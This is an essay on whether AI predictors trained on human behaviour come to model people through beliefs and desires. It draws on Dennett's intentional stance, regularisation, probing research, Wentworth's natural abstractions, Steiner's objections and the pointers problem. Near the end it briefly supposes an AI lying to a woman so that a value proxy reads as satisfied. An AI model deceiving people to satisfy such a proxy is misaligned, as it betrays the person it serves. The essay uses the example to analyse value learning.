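# Would an AI trained to predict people come to model them in terms of beliefs and desires?

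## The intentional stance and the question about learned models

The intentional stance is a way of predicting something by treating it as a rational agent that acts on its beliefs to get what it desires. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) named it and held that people use it on one another all day, mostly without noticing. For example, a driver brakes because they think the woman on the kerb wants to cross and hasn't seen the car.

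Machines now also predict what people will do, such as which link someone will click or which word a writer will put next. Engineers build these machines by giving them records of what people did or wrote and adjusting them until their predictions fit. They do not usually program in the idea that people believe and want things. A machine built this way might end up with something like the intentional stance, or it might predict people in a quite different way.

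### Dennett's three stances

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, compared the intentional stance with two others, using a chess-playing computer as his example. From the physical stance, one predicts a thing from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. For the chess computer, that would mean tracing energy through every circuit until a move came out, which is possible in principle but unworkable. From the design stance, one ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as designed, so a programmer could predict the computer's move by following its program. The best programs of 1971 were already too complicated for that, so a human opponent did better to take the intentional stance and ask what move would be best for a player who wanted to win and knew where the pieces stood.

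Ten years later Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, laid the procedure out in steps:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

Dennett's rule for beliefs is to attribute to the agent every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. Someone who watched a friend load a gun, for example, knows that it is loaded. To attribute a false belief, one must explain how the agent came to hold it, perhaps through a lie or a trick of the light, and that explanation will consist mostly of true beliefs. For desires, one starts with a standard list, such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, then adds whatever the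 agent believes is a good means to those ends. One assumes at first that the agent is perfectly rational, then lowers that estimate as evidence comes in.

Dennett gives an everyday example in which Mrs Gardner answers the phone in her kitchen and an eavesdropper hears her side of the call. The eavesdropper learns that the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and hears her ask him to pick up a bottle of wine. From this, the eavesdropper predicts that a car will stop in the drive within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them holding a bottle. To do so, the eavesdropper needs only to assume that the caller wants the dinner to go well, now believes that it calls for wine, and knows where shops are.

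Dennett then imagines a Martian physicist who makes the same prediction from the physical stance. The Martian has to calculate everything, including the braking that prevents a collision at an intersection five miles away. Dennett gives no design-stance version, but a physiologist might treat the caller as an assembly of working parts, in which hearing a request stores an errand, seeing a shop retrieves it and a red light triggers the braking foot. The physiologist might then predict that the caller will bring the bottle, assuming that every part does its job. Dennett observed in 1971 that people fall back on something like this when they can no longer make sense of someone's conduct as rational. They predict what that person will do from how the person has reacted before.

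All three stances lead to the same prediction about the bottle of wine, so we cannot tell from a correct forecast about a person which stance produced it. This is the main reason it is hard to tell which stance is used by a machine that has learned to forecast people's behavior.

The intentional stance also gives only coarse predictions. Dennett conceded that it cannot predict the exact words of a politician's speech, though it may predict with confidence which side the politician will take. A machine whose whole task is to predict exact words would therefore need other methods for much of its work.

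### Training, overfitting and regularisation

Here, a predictor is any model trained to predict what people do or write, whatever its internal workings. Language models are a familiar example. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes the first and longest phase of their training. Engineers give the model the opening of a passage that somebody wrote, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every word or fragment of a word). After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "aardvark" a low one. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters so that the word that actually came next would have received a higher probability, and moves on to another passage. No step in this process labels what the writer believed or wanted. If the model comes to track beliefs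 and desires, it does so because tracking them helps it predict the next word.

A good score on the training passages matters only if the model also does well on new ones. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give the example of a shopper at the market in Groningen who wants to pick out good mangoes by colour and softness, going by those she has already eaten. She could plot the old mangoes on a chart and separate the good from the bad with a straight line, or with a line that wriggles around individual fruits to get every one right. The wriggling line will probably do badly on new mangoes because it overfits, which means that it fits accidents in the old data as well as the pattern.

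Regularisation is any addition to training that trades some fit to the training data for a simpler or better-generalising model. In its plainest form it changes what the training program minimises. Let E(h) be the share of training examples that a model h gets wrong, and C(h) some measure of how complicated h is. Without regularisation the program looks for the h with the smallest E(h). With it, the program looks for the smallest value of

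E(h) + λ · C(h)

where the number λ sets how much error a given saving in complexity is worth. At λ = 0 the shopper gets her wriggling line. A moderate λ gives the straight one, even if two or three old mangoes now fall on the wrong side. If λ is very large she gets a rule too crude to be of use, such as "all mangoes are good", and this opposite failure goes by the name of underfitting.

Large neural networks complicate this picture. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) reviews how a model's error on new data changes as the model gets bigger. The error falls and then rises, as the mango story would suggest, and peaks at about the size where the model can fit every training example exactly. Beyond that size the error falls again, so very large networks can fit their training data perfectly and still predict well. A common explanation is that many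 different settings of the network would fit perfectly, and training tends to find the simpler ones. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) treats this tendency as implicit regularisation, in contrast to the explicit kind that engineers add. If the explanation is right, large predictors are under some pressure towards simplicity even when nobody has added a penalty for complexity.

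"Simpler", though, has a technical meaning here. It may mean that the numbers inside the network are small, or that a short description would capture them. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that these explanations rely on simplicity more than they can justify, since no theorem links that sort of simplicity in a single model to success on new data. A model that is simple by such a measure also may not look simple to a person.

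### Steiner's hypothesis

Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment (the effort to get AI systems to pursue what people actually intend), suggested in 2019 that the intentional stance is perhaps in some sense the "obvious" way to model humans, and that regularisation can encourage a model to do the obvious thing. In the example of Mrs Gardner's kitchen, a predictor with unlimited storage could record a separate outcome for every telephone call it had encountered. If regularisation penalised complexity, it might work better to keep a short note of what each caller wants and knows, and to work out the rest from that.

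Steiner thought this idea was worth testing in an experiment, but he had doubts about it. In *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, he wrote that he expected an AI scored only on prediction to face pressure to describe people at a lower level of abstraction than the one where their values appear.

He asked because of value learning, the project of getting an AI to infer what people want from evidence about them. Good forecasts are not enough for that. A model might accurately predict that a certain man will drive without his seatbelt, but contain nothing to show whether he likes the risk or wants to live and can't be bothered to buckle up. An AI that is supposed to help him needs to be able to tell which is true. In *The artificial intentional stance*, Steiner argues that "what the humans want" has to be a part of the AI's model that the rest of the system can access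 and use in planning.

He also thought that adding such a part to a model of some other kind would not work. If someone wants to eat a strawberry, the desire is about something they can buy, pick or put in their mouth, and a model that describes the world as particles contains no such thing. The model would also need to describe eating on the human scale. In *The AI is the model*, Steiner makes the same point about wanting to go to the gym, and concludes that abstraction is "contagious". If ordinary training for prediction produced this whole way of describing the world, it would do much of the work of value learning. Otherwise, someone would have to deliberately train a model to describe the world this way.

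People also debate whether to take the intentional stance towards AI systems. This debate is easy to confuse with Steiner's question, partly because Dennett's first example was a computer. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if describing such systems as agents is useful, perhaps even indispensable, that is good evidence that they are agents. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns against that inference. Herrmann and Levinstein are also looking for beliefs in the language model itself. Steiner's question is about how an AI models people, and a network could model people as believers without having beliefs of its own.

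### What "adopting the stance" could mean

Steiner's suggestion leaves open what a network would have to contain for it to be true. We can distinguish three conditions, each stricter than the last.

- Information. The model's activations, the numbers it computes internally on the way to an output, carry information about what people believe and desire.
- Variables. The model has distinct internal variables for these things, so that what it holds about a person's belief can change while what it holds about her desire stays put.
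- Use. The model's predictions depend on those variables by default, in the ordinary run of predicting, without a question that brings beliefs up.

Researchers usually test whether a network's internal activations contain a piece of information by training a small classifier, called a probe, to read it from them. To test whether the network uses that information, they need a causal intervention, in which they change the activations and see whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts.

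A hypothetical case shows how a network could satisfy only the first condition. Engineers train it on recordings from a shared kitchen to predict where people will stand and what they will reach for. Anna puts the milk in the fridge. Later Ben moves it to the table, sometimes while she is watching and sometimes while she is out. The network keeps a running record of who is in the room and where the objects are, because that helps it predict where people will stand next. By Dennett's rule, Anna believes what she was in a position to learn, so anyone with that record can work out where she thinks the milk is. A probe can learn to make the same inference, perhaps almost without error.

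Yet the network may predict where Anna will reach only from the pattern that people who come into the kitchen in the morning open the fridge. It would then predict that she opens the fridge even on mornings when she watched Ben move the milk. If the engineers overwrote the network's record of who was present, its forecast of where Anna will stand would change, but not its forecast of where she will reach for the milk. The network would have no variable for her belief, only a record of who was present, from which an outsider can work out what she believes.

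Real networks do carry information that they don't use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense couldn't help. Probes could still identify the tense of new sentences from the networks' activations with an accuracy of 78 to 82 per cent or slightly more, where guessing would give 50. Much of the information came from the word representations that the networks started with. When the researchers started with random ones instead, accuracy fell to between 60 and 63 per cent. Human writing is full of words like "thought" and "hoped", so a language model could likewise carry information about beliefs that comes from its word representations and that it doesn't use.

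Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found the same gap in an image network that counts shapes. In its last layers, a probe could read the total from the activations at a single shape more than 90 per cent of the time, but replacing those activations with ones from a picture with a different total did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the total poorly, yet swapping the activations could change the answer. A probe's failure to recover information is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't use it.

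Interventions also need care, because changing a component may alter the output without showing what the component does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates causal relevance from causal role. The attendance list in the kitchen network is causally relevant to forecasts about Anna, but its role concerns where she is standing. To show that the network uses her belief, engineers would have to change only its record of where she thinks the milk is. They would then have to find that the network predicts she will reach toward the table instead of the fridge, while its forecast for Ben, who knows where he put the milk, stays the same.

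## The case that prediction leads to beliefs and desires

Steiner had only a hunch that beliefs and desires are the obvious way to model people, but Dennett and the alignment researcher John Wentworth give arguments for it. Dennett argues that beliefs and desires pick out a real pattern in what people do, and that using it saves an enormous amount of calculation. Wentworth argues that very different predictors tend to end up with the same summaries of the world, because they all have to leave out most of the detail.

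### Dennett's Martians

In *True Believers*, Dennett answers an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In the objection, Martians understand people as easily as an engineer understands a thermostat. They can predict the closing Dow Jones average days in advance by tracking the particles on Wall Street, without ever treating a broker as someone who wants or believes anything. It then seems that people are believers only from the point of view of observers who can't do the physics.

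Dennett replied that these Martians would be missing something. They might predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move on the telephone and how his vocal cords will vibrate as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But countless other movements, even those of a different person, would have had the same effect on the market, because each would have been a way of ordering 500 shares. A Martian who doesn't see this could predict the one event correctly without knowing which others would have led to the same result.

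The intentional stance lets people predict a long way ahead because its predictions don't depend on who says what to whom. Dennett imagines that the US secretary of state announces that he is a paid agent of the KGB. Nobody has seen this happen, yet anyone can predict that the president will meet the cabinet, that the secretary will lose his duties during an investigation, and that newspapers will print editorials and readers will write letters about it.

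The story of the Martians supports Dennett's claim that the pattern is objective, but Steiner's hypothesis needs more than an objective pattern. The Martians predict perfectly without using the pattern, and a machine with their powers that was scored only on its forecasts would lose nothing by missing it too. The pattern is useful to real machines because they lack those powers, so we need to know how much work it saves them.

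### Short descriptions and their errors

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) offers a way to measure this. It shows six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. Dennett's program printed each row in alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, starting with black, so that the rows together form a line of five black squares. It also corrupted some of the dots at random. The noise ranges from 1 per cent in the clearest picture to 50 per cent in the worst, where the squares have vanished.

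Sending one of these pictures dot by dot takes 900 bits. We could instead send the rule ("ten black, ten white, repeat") and a list of the dots that break it. Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone has found that description.

Dennett doesn't work out the lengths, but a standard formula from information theory gives them. If a share p of the dots break the rule, and they fall at random, the shortest code for the exceptions needs on average about

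900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)] bits.

| Dots that break the rule | Bits needed for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 33% | 823 |
| 50% | 900 |

Including the rule adds a few dozen bits to the message. It still shortens the message overall when a third of the dots are wrong, but makes it longer when half are wrong. Beliefs and desires could likewise be a real pattern even though people forget things, make mistakes and act against their own interests.

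Often we don't need every detail, so we must decide how many errors to accept. Dennett imagines two gamblers betting on the next dot. Jones uses the plain rule on the picture with 33 per cent noise and looks for odds that allow for his losses. Brown has found a further regularity in what Jones treats as noise, which gives him a much more complicated rule that fails only 5 per cent of the time. Brown tells Jones that Jones's pattern is a mere appearance. Jones answers that he is getting just as rich, because his simpler rule lets him make more bets. Dennett thinks that both patterns are real, and that the choice between them depends on how dangerous errors are and how much calculation one can do. Engineers make Jones's choice when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's.

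When engineers train a network with a penalty for complexity, they set a similar trade-off by choosing the penalty's weight, λ. A large λ favours Jones's rule and a small one Brown's. However, λ penalises only a rule's complexity, whereas Jones was also saving time.

Dennett uses John Conway's Game of Life to show how much calculation the intentional stance can save. The game is a grid of cells that are each on or off, and a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and the number of its neighbours that are on. Anyone who applies the rule can predict the grid perfectly. In principle, someone could arrange the cells to work as a computer that plays chess. An observer who realised this could predict the grid by working out White's best move, instead of calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. This prediction could fail, because the program may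 play badly or stray cells may drift in and break it. Dennett thinks the saving is just as large with people. Anyone can predict that someone will duck when a brick comes at them, but nobody could do it by tracing the light from the brick to the eye and the signals from nerve to nerve.

This is a strong argument that the pattern exists and takes little computation to use, but a weaker argument that a network will find it. Dennett points out that if we rewrote the picture with 10 per cent noise as a string of hexadecimal digits, hardly anyone would notice a pattern, although it would still be there. Creatures with other senses or interests might notice patterns that people miss. He also accepts that two interpretations of the same woman could predict her equally well over the long run yet disagree about crucial cases, with no further fact to settle which is right. He never measured how long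 a belief-and-desire description of a person would be, though others have since formally compared descriptions of agents and mechanisms.

A network might also benefit from the pattern without containing separate variables for beliefs and desires. Dennett compares the rules of rational thought to the principles of aerodynamics, which shaped birds' wings even though birds don't represent those principles.

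### Wentworth's natural abstractions

John Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, gives a reason to think that learners will find patterns of this sort. The exact positions of the molecules in a tree make no detectable difference across a field, because the movement of the air in between drowns out their effects. A much smaller set of facts, such as the tree's size and shape, does make a difference at that distance. Wentworth defines an abstraction as a summary of the information about a thing that matters far away, and calls it natural if the summary stays much the same however we define "far away".

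Wentworth gave more examples in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 interview on the podcast AXRP. Each time billiard balls collide, any uncertainty about their direction roughly doubles, so after a few collisions it can matter whether a ball started a nanometre to one side. A ruler isn't precise enough to predict where the balls will end up. A water bottle is much easier to predict because, although it contains a huge number of particles, six numbers are enough to describe its position and orientation.

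Dennett's stockbroker fits this account well. The market receives an order for 500 shares and nothing about the broker's fingers.

A model that tracked every molecule wouldn't need such summaries. Wentworth expects real systems to use them because they can't hold that much information, and won't be able to any time soon. He also cites findings that many networks trained for prediction contain a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, that responds to trees. This happens across different designs and training data, which suggests that the cause lies in the world rather than in how any one network was built.

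He then extends the argument to people. He thinks "human" is a natural abstraction, like "tree", and that people have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns, as one component of a larger summary. He puts the chance at about 70 per cent that a broad class of systems trained for prediction, including neural networks, will develop a simple embedding of human values, meaning that some fairly simple feature of the network's activations would correspond to what people value. He puts the chance of the whole path, from training for prediction to an AI that pursues those values, at about 10 per cent.

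His largest doubt was whether the theory carries over from objects, such as trees, to properties of objects, such as values. He also thought natural abstraction might be the wrong way to think about the question altogether. Even if it was, he thought simple embeddings had a reasonable chance, because networks have them for many other complicated things.

In the comments on his essay, Wentworth said he is fairly confident that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions. He is much less confident that human values are, because cultures differ over values far more than over what counts as a tree. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) also gave a probability of perhaps 10 to 20 per cent to the view he attributes to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that natural abstraction basically fails and AI systems will use concepts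 quite alien to ours.

So the 70 per cent is one researcher's extrapolation from trees to values, which is a long step because pictures show trees directly but not desires. But the variation between cultures may matter less for Steiner's question than for Wentworth's. Cultures differ in what people want, but people everywhere who want something and think they know where it is tend to look there. A predictor could learn this pattern without learning anything as intricate as a person's values.

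### Containing values and pointing to them

Wentworth's estimate depends on a distinction between containing human values and being able to point to them. A model that simulated every molecule in a group of people would contain their values in the same way that their bodies do, and it could predict anything their values led them to do. The simulation would also contain the answer to whether the man who drives without a seatbelt likes the risk, but we couldn't find it without a translation from molecules to values, which the simulation doesn't include. Alignment researchers call a closely related difficulty the pointers problem.

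Wentworth argues that any model that predicts people well enough must contain their values in some form, because it has to predict the parts of the world those values affect. To point to the values, however, Wentworth concludes that we also need a simple translation between the model and the values.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when one predictor's concepts are guaranteed to be found in another. Suppose Alice and Bob make identical predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains them with a latent variable, a quantity that a model uses to explain its data but never observes directly. Given the value of either latent variable, X₁ carries no further information about X₂. Alice's variable is guaranteed to be computable from Bob's, whatever model he uses, if and only if her variable can also be computed from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone.

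The temperature of a gas meets this condition, because two separate portions of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, and either portion is enough to determine it. The condition is necessary because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable, so Alice's must be computable from each. It is sufficient because anything that can be computed from each observation alone can also be computed from any latent variable that explains the connection between them.

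Desires meet the condition only some of the time. We can't tell from a single drive without a seatbelt whether the man likes the risk. But if X₁ is everything he did last year and X₂ is everything he did this year, either may be enough to tell. In a similar example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol flips a biased coin a thousand times and then a thousand times more. She would learn little from a single flip, but the two batches will very probably have the same median unless the coin is almost fair. By this reasoning, a lasting desire is more likely to meet the condition than a passing belief, such as where Anna thinks the milk is, which may show in only one thing she does.

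Even where the condition holds, the theorem guarantees only that Alice's variable is some function of Bob's, and that function could be extremely complicated. In Wentworth's terms, Bob's model would contain her concept, but people might be unable to point to it. He said in the AXRP interview that a system could perform perfectly while encrypting everything on the way in and decrypting it on the way out. He expects natural abstractions because training favours solutions that still work after small changes to the network's parameters or to the data. If he is right, a simple embedding of Alice's concept would come from this implicit regularisation as well as from the pressure to predict.

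### Habits, roles and norms

So far, the argument has assumed that attributing beliefs and desires to people is the efficient way to predict them. The philosopher Kristin Andrews thinks people often predict one another in other ways. Her view is called pluralistic folk psychology, where "folk psychology" means the way ordinary people make sense of one another.

Andrews, Spaulding and Westra (2020), in *Introduction to Folk Psychology*, give the example of a car approaching a red light. An onlooker can predict that it will stop from what drivers do at red lights, without considering what this driver believes. They also cite Heidi Maibom, a philosopher, whose example is a customer predicting what a waiter will do. The customer may have views about what the waiter believes and wants, but these could be quite wrong without affecting the prediction, which depends on knowing what waiters do. Ghijsen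 (2019), in *Traits, beliefs and dispositions in a pluralistic folk psychology*, adds the examples of a colleague who always gets a coffee when she arrives at the office and a cinema audience that we expect to keep quiet.

People also predict from character. Andrews (2008), in *It's in your nature*, argues that a personality trait is not shorthand for a set of beliefs and desires. We sometimes predict what people will do from traits they would deny having, which therefore can't be their own reasons for acting. Andrews finds both methods in the Sherlock Holmes stories. Holmes predicts from beliefs and desires when he makes a woman think her house is on fire, expecting her to run to save a hidden photograph. When he is looking for the missing Neville St. Clair, he reasons from what sort of man St. Clair is.

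If habits and roles are enough for most forecasts, a network under pressure to stay simple might learn only those. The hypothetical kitchen network did this when it learned that people who enter in the morning open the fridge.

Defenders of the traditional view reply that these other methods implicitly rely on beliefs and desires. In a passage that Ghijsen quotes, Evan Westra asks how we know when a trait will show itself. Even a generous diner won't leave a large tip after awful service, but the day of the week won't affect how much she tips. Westra answers that what matters is which features the diner believes are relevant to her goals. Ghijsen objects that we seldom know a stranger's beliefs in that much detail. We know that service matters and the day of the week doesn't because we know about restaurants. Saying that the colleague wants coffee doesn't help either. She may not want any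 later in the day, or on a morning at home, so attributing the desire to her adds nothing to what we know from her habit.

Ghijsen seems right about restaurants and offices. However, knowledge of restaurants is of little use in a cinema, and a predictor that relied on this sort of knowledge would need to learn each setting separately. Westra also argues that reasoning about beliefs and desires works in highly unfamiliar situations, and his case is stronger here. Nobody has a habit to draw on when a secretary of state confesses to working for the KGB. Even Maibom accepts that if the waiter sat down and started eating the customers' food, they might need to work out what he was thinking.

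A machine trained to predict people may therefore rely on their habits where those are enough, and on their beliefs and desires where they aren't. How much it uses each would depend on its data. Training rewards accuracy averaged over all the examples, so a model trained on a million ordinary waiters and one hungry one would gain almost no accuracy by modeling that waiter's hunger. Such a model might have variables for beliefs and desires and still make most of its forecasts without them.

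### What happens as computing power grows

Dennett's and Wentworth's arguments both depend on limits to what a predictor can calculate. Dennett accepts that, for a predictor that can do the calculations, the physical stance gives better predictions than the design stance, which gives better predictions than the intentional stance. Wentworth's argument applies only to systems that cannot hold all the low-level detail. More powerful predictors therefore gain less from using beliefs and desires to simplify the calculation.

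Dennett's Martians can observe every particle, so more computing power alone would not turn a predictor into one of them. A language model receives text, and no amount of calculation will recover the positions of a writer's molecules from what they wrote. Similarly, a faster computer doesn't help someone predict the paths of billiard balls if they have only a ruler to measure the balls' positions.

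A powerful predictor is more likely to resemble Brown, the gambler with the complicated rule. It could learn regularities in what the intentional stance treats as noise, such as the mistakes people make when they are tired. It might add these as corrections to a model of beliefs and desires, or find a different description that covers both the pattern and the exceptions. The philosopher Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find a description so much better that people would stop talking about beliefs, except perhaps in daily life. Dennett thought this was possible but offered to discuss odds with anyone who wanted to bet on it.

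Lucius Bushnaq, commenting on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, gave a reason to think that even a very capable predictor would keep track of what people are aiming at. He compared people's confused attempts to say what they value to students' attempts at a maths problem. Knowing the right answer helps us predict the students' errors. In the same way, it is easier to predict how someone will bungle a dinner party if we know that they want it to go well. But this advantage shrinks as the predictor sees more data. Someone who had marked a million exam scripts could learn the common wrong answers without ever solving the problem.

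## The case that a strong predictor will model people in its own way

The exam marker could predict students very well without doing any mathematics. Steiner came to suspect that a strong predictor might predict people in much the same way. His 2019 essay proposed his hypothesis and also explained why he was losing confidence in it. He used to think that if engineers found the right kind of model of a person and trained it to predict, it would learn the person's values automatically, but by the end of the essay he leaned towards thinking that no such model exists.

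### Clear values or realistic people

Suppose engineers design the structure of a model of a person by hand, with one part for beliefs and another for values, and let training fill in the numbers. The values are easiest to read if the model assumes that people always choose what they believe best serves their values. But people buy lottery tickets and leave their seatbelts unfastened. A model that allows for no mistakes has to represent them as valuing lottery tickets and driving unbelted for their own sake. It also has to represent them as not much minding whether humanity survives, because they aren't doing everything they could to ensure it.

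A more realistic model lets people be lazy or biased, but then their behaviour no longer settles what they value. Take the man who drives without a seatbelt, and suppose that he does buckle up on three drives in ten. A simple model of him might be

log [p / (1 − p)] = v − b

where p is the chance that he buckles up, v is how much he values the protection, and b is how strongly laziness holds him back. When p is 0.3, the left side is about −0.85. One solution is v = −0.85 and b = 0, which describes a man who mildly enjoys the risk and isn't lazy at all. Another is v = 5 and b = 5.85, which describes a man who very much wants to live and is extremely lazy. Both predict 30 per cent on every drive, so watching more drives of the same kind will never tell us which is right.

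Other evidence might help. In a car whose belt fastened itself, a lazy man would probably leave it on and a man who liked the risk might take it off. But to tell the two men apart this way, we have to assume that laziness works the same way in both cars. More generally, Steiner argues that each kind of mistake we allow for gives the model another way to explain the same behaviour. There is also a proof that preferring simpler explanations doesn't remove this ambiguity.

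A reader asked Steiner why it is irrational to drive without a seatbelt. He replied that we have no grounds for calling it irrational until we describe people in terms of values. We could instead predict someone's next movement from their atoms, and say that whatever they did next was what they valued most. This description would fit everything they did, so it would never show a conflict between their actions and what they wanted.

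Steiner's main concern is that any model flexible enough to learn human values is probably also flexible enough to predict people without thinking about them as people do. If so, engineers who want an AI to take the intentional stance might have to deliberately train it to do so, using a penalty far more complicated than the usual ones. He isn't sure where they would get such a penalty. If they had to learn it from data, they would need a way to check that they had learned the right one.

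However, training may not make a flexible model do everything it can. The shopper in Groningen could have drawn a wriggling line through her mango data, but a moderate penalty gave her a straight one. The kitchen network likewise has room for both a rule about opening the fridge in the morning and a record of where Anna thinks the milk is. Steiner's argument shows that accuracy alone doesn't guarantee that the network will learn the record. Which it learns will depend on its data and on which is simpler for it to represent.

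The ambiguity about values is also a bigger problem for value learning than for the idea that predictors will adopt the intentional stance. Both models of the man in the car take that stance, because both represent him as wanting something and more or less managing to act on it. They differ only in which desire they attribute to him.

### More than one psychology

Steiner also doubted that a predictor with limited computing power would adopt the stance because it is efficient. He accepted that efficiency may be why people use the stance, but pointed out that the psychological models people use have changed over history, so there must be more than one efficient way to model people. For instance, doctors once explained an angry man's temper by an excess of yellow bile, and a follower of Freud might have explained it by a repressed wish. An AI might settle on yet another model, one that no human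 culture has used.

These theories disagree about why the man is angry, but all are compatible with the prediction that he will look for his hat where he thinks he left it. People have held many theories of temperament and motive, but it is harder to think of a society that didn't explain actions by what people wanted and thought. But everyone in those societies had a human brain, so we can infer little from their agreement about what a machine would do.

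In *Take 4* of his *Alignment Hot Take Advent Calendar*, Steiner (2022) makes a similar argument against natural abstractions, the summaries that Wentworth expects very different learners to share. He observes that people have several ways of talking about one another, and that they call more than one of the resulting concepts "human values". If any of these concepts is natural enough for an AI to learn, probably nearly all of them are. So the AI's concept of human values might not be the one its engineers had in mind.

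*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that some abstractions are more natural than others, and an AI will mostly use the most natural ones. For values, the most natural abstraction might be a minimal summary of what the various concepts have in common. But as a commenter objected, this seems to concede that the AI would learn something other than the values we wanted it to.

The objection is a good one if we want the AI to act on those values. But if we only want to know whether it will take the intentional stance, having many candidates for what a person values may even make that more likely. For example, we could describe what a man on a diet wants by what he buys, by what he says he wants, or by what he would want if he thought about it for longer. A predictor that used any of these descriptions would be treating him as someone with desires.

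In the next post in the series, Steiner argues that neural networks are "lazy". Once a network has found one way to solve a problem, it gains little from finding a second, so the concepts it ends up with may depend heavily on the random numbers it started with. He suspects that a predictor needs only very basic concepts, such as "discrete object", and that "human values" isn't one of them. This argument is more worrying because the alternative to the stance only has to be easier to find, even if it is no better. The rule that people open the fridge in the morning is a plausible example. But if the rule often fails, as when Anna regularly watches Ben move the milk and then goes straight to the table, the network can still become more accurate by learning why.

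### How far the stance spreads

Steiner's point about the strawberry, that a model can't represent the desire without human-scale concepts to go with it, suggests that the intentional stance may also require a model to represent a great deal. He connects this to what the psychologist James J. Gibson called affordances, the things our surroundings allow us to do. Most of us see a door as something to open or lock, while an experienced thief may see ways to get past it. An AI that took the intentional stance would need to describe the whole world in terms of what people can do with it, and would need a somewhat different description to predict the thief.

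This complicates the idea that a predictor could save space by noting what each person wants. In Mrs Gardner's case, "he wants to bring wine" is a short note only for a model that already has concepts of wine, shops and dinner guests. A machine that described the world as particles would have to learn a second description of almost everything to use that note. A penalty on complexity could then push the machine away from modelling people in terms of beliefs and desires.

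But few machines that predict people work from data about particles. A language model learns from text in which "strawberry" often appears near "eat" and "ripe", and a shopping site's predictor learns from records of products and purchases. These machines need human-scale concepts whether or not they model people in terms of beliefs and desires, so adding beliefs and desires would take much less extra work. Steiner's argument applies better to a machine that learns about people from raw video or other sensor readings.

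He also worried that an AI might take the stance towards the wrong thing. In some proposals for value learning, the AI treats its data as a partner's choices and works out what that partner wants. But the data come from the whole universe, and the part the AI picks out as its partner may not be one human being. For example, a predictor of text messages might treat a writer and her phone's autocorrect as a single agent. A predictor of what people watch might treat a family sharing an account as one viewer who likes cartoons in the afternoon and thrillers at night. It might predict this viewer very well until the parents went away for a week and the thrillers stopped. If that happened often enough in the training data, the predictor would do better by modelling the parents and children separately.

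In a comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky expects an AI's concepts to differ from ours more in some areas than in others. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI, but he expects less overlap for affordances and actions, and least for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, an AI might have no notion of "easy to understand" and instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them. He thinks human values are heavily reflective. This view is more moderate than the one Wentworth quotes from him, that an AI's thoughts are "utterly alien on a staggering scale".

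Lucius Bushnaq replied that if human values depend on what goes on inside people, so do predictions of what people will do. A good predictor would therefore have to represent some of what goes on inside them, however different its own mind was. This seems right for many beliefs. To represent that Anna thinks the milk is in the fridge, a predictor needs concepts of Anna, milk and fridges, but doesn't need to resemble her. The argument is less clearly right for desires. A machine could learn that Anna likes chocolate, but it couldn't taste a new dessert to guess whether she would like that too. Its concept of what she finds appealing might match hers for familiar foods but not for new ones.

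### The pointers problem

What a person wants may not correspond to anything in the AI's model of the world. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, gives the example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do to help.

Suppose a woman leaves out a saucer of milk every night for a spirit she believes lives in her house. She can see whether the saucer is empty, but not whether the spirit is content. She cares about the spirit's mood, which is a latent variable in her model of the world. She infers it from the saucer and from how her week has gone. In the AI's model, a neighbour's cat comes in at night and drinks the milk, and there is no spirit.

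In Wentworth's simplified model, a person chooses the action that maximizes the expected value of u(Z), where Z is the set of latent variables in their picture of the world and u measures how much they value each state of those variables. The AI has its own variables, W, and the pointers problem is to find which function of W, if any, corresponds to Z. The woman wants the spirit to be content, so we need a function of W that corresponds to the spirit's mood. We could try "the saucer is empty by morning", but the cat empties the saucer whatever mood the spirit is in. We could also try "the woman believes that the spirit is content", but the AI could make that true by lying to her.

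Most of what people want is less troublesome than this, because it concerns things like trees and other people, which Wentworth expects even a very different mind to recognise. But he thinks an AI generally faces a dilemma. If it uses the person's picture of the world, it may predict badly, and if it uses its own, the person's values may not be defined in it.

A machine that only has to predict the woman can avoid this dilemma. It can keep its own picture of the world, which has no spirit in it, and include a record of what she believes. It can then predict that she will put out the milk tonight, and perhaps put out more after a week of bad luck. People do the same whenever they attribute a false belief to someone. The pointers problem is therefore a serious obstacle to giving people what they want, but it gives little reason to expect that a predictor won't represent their wants.

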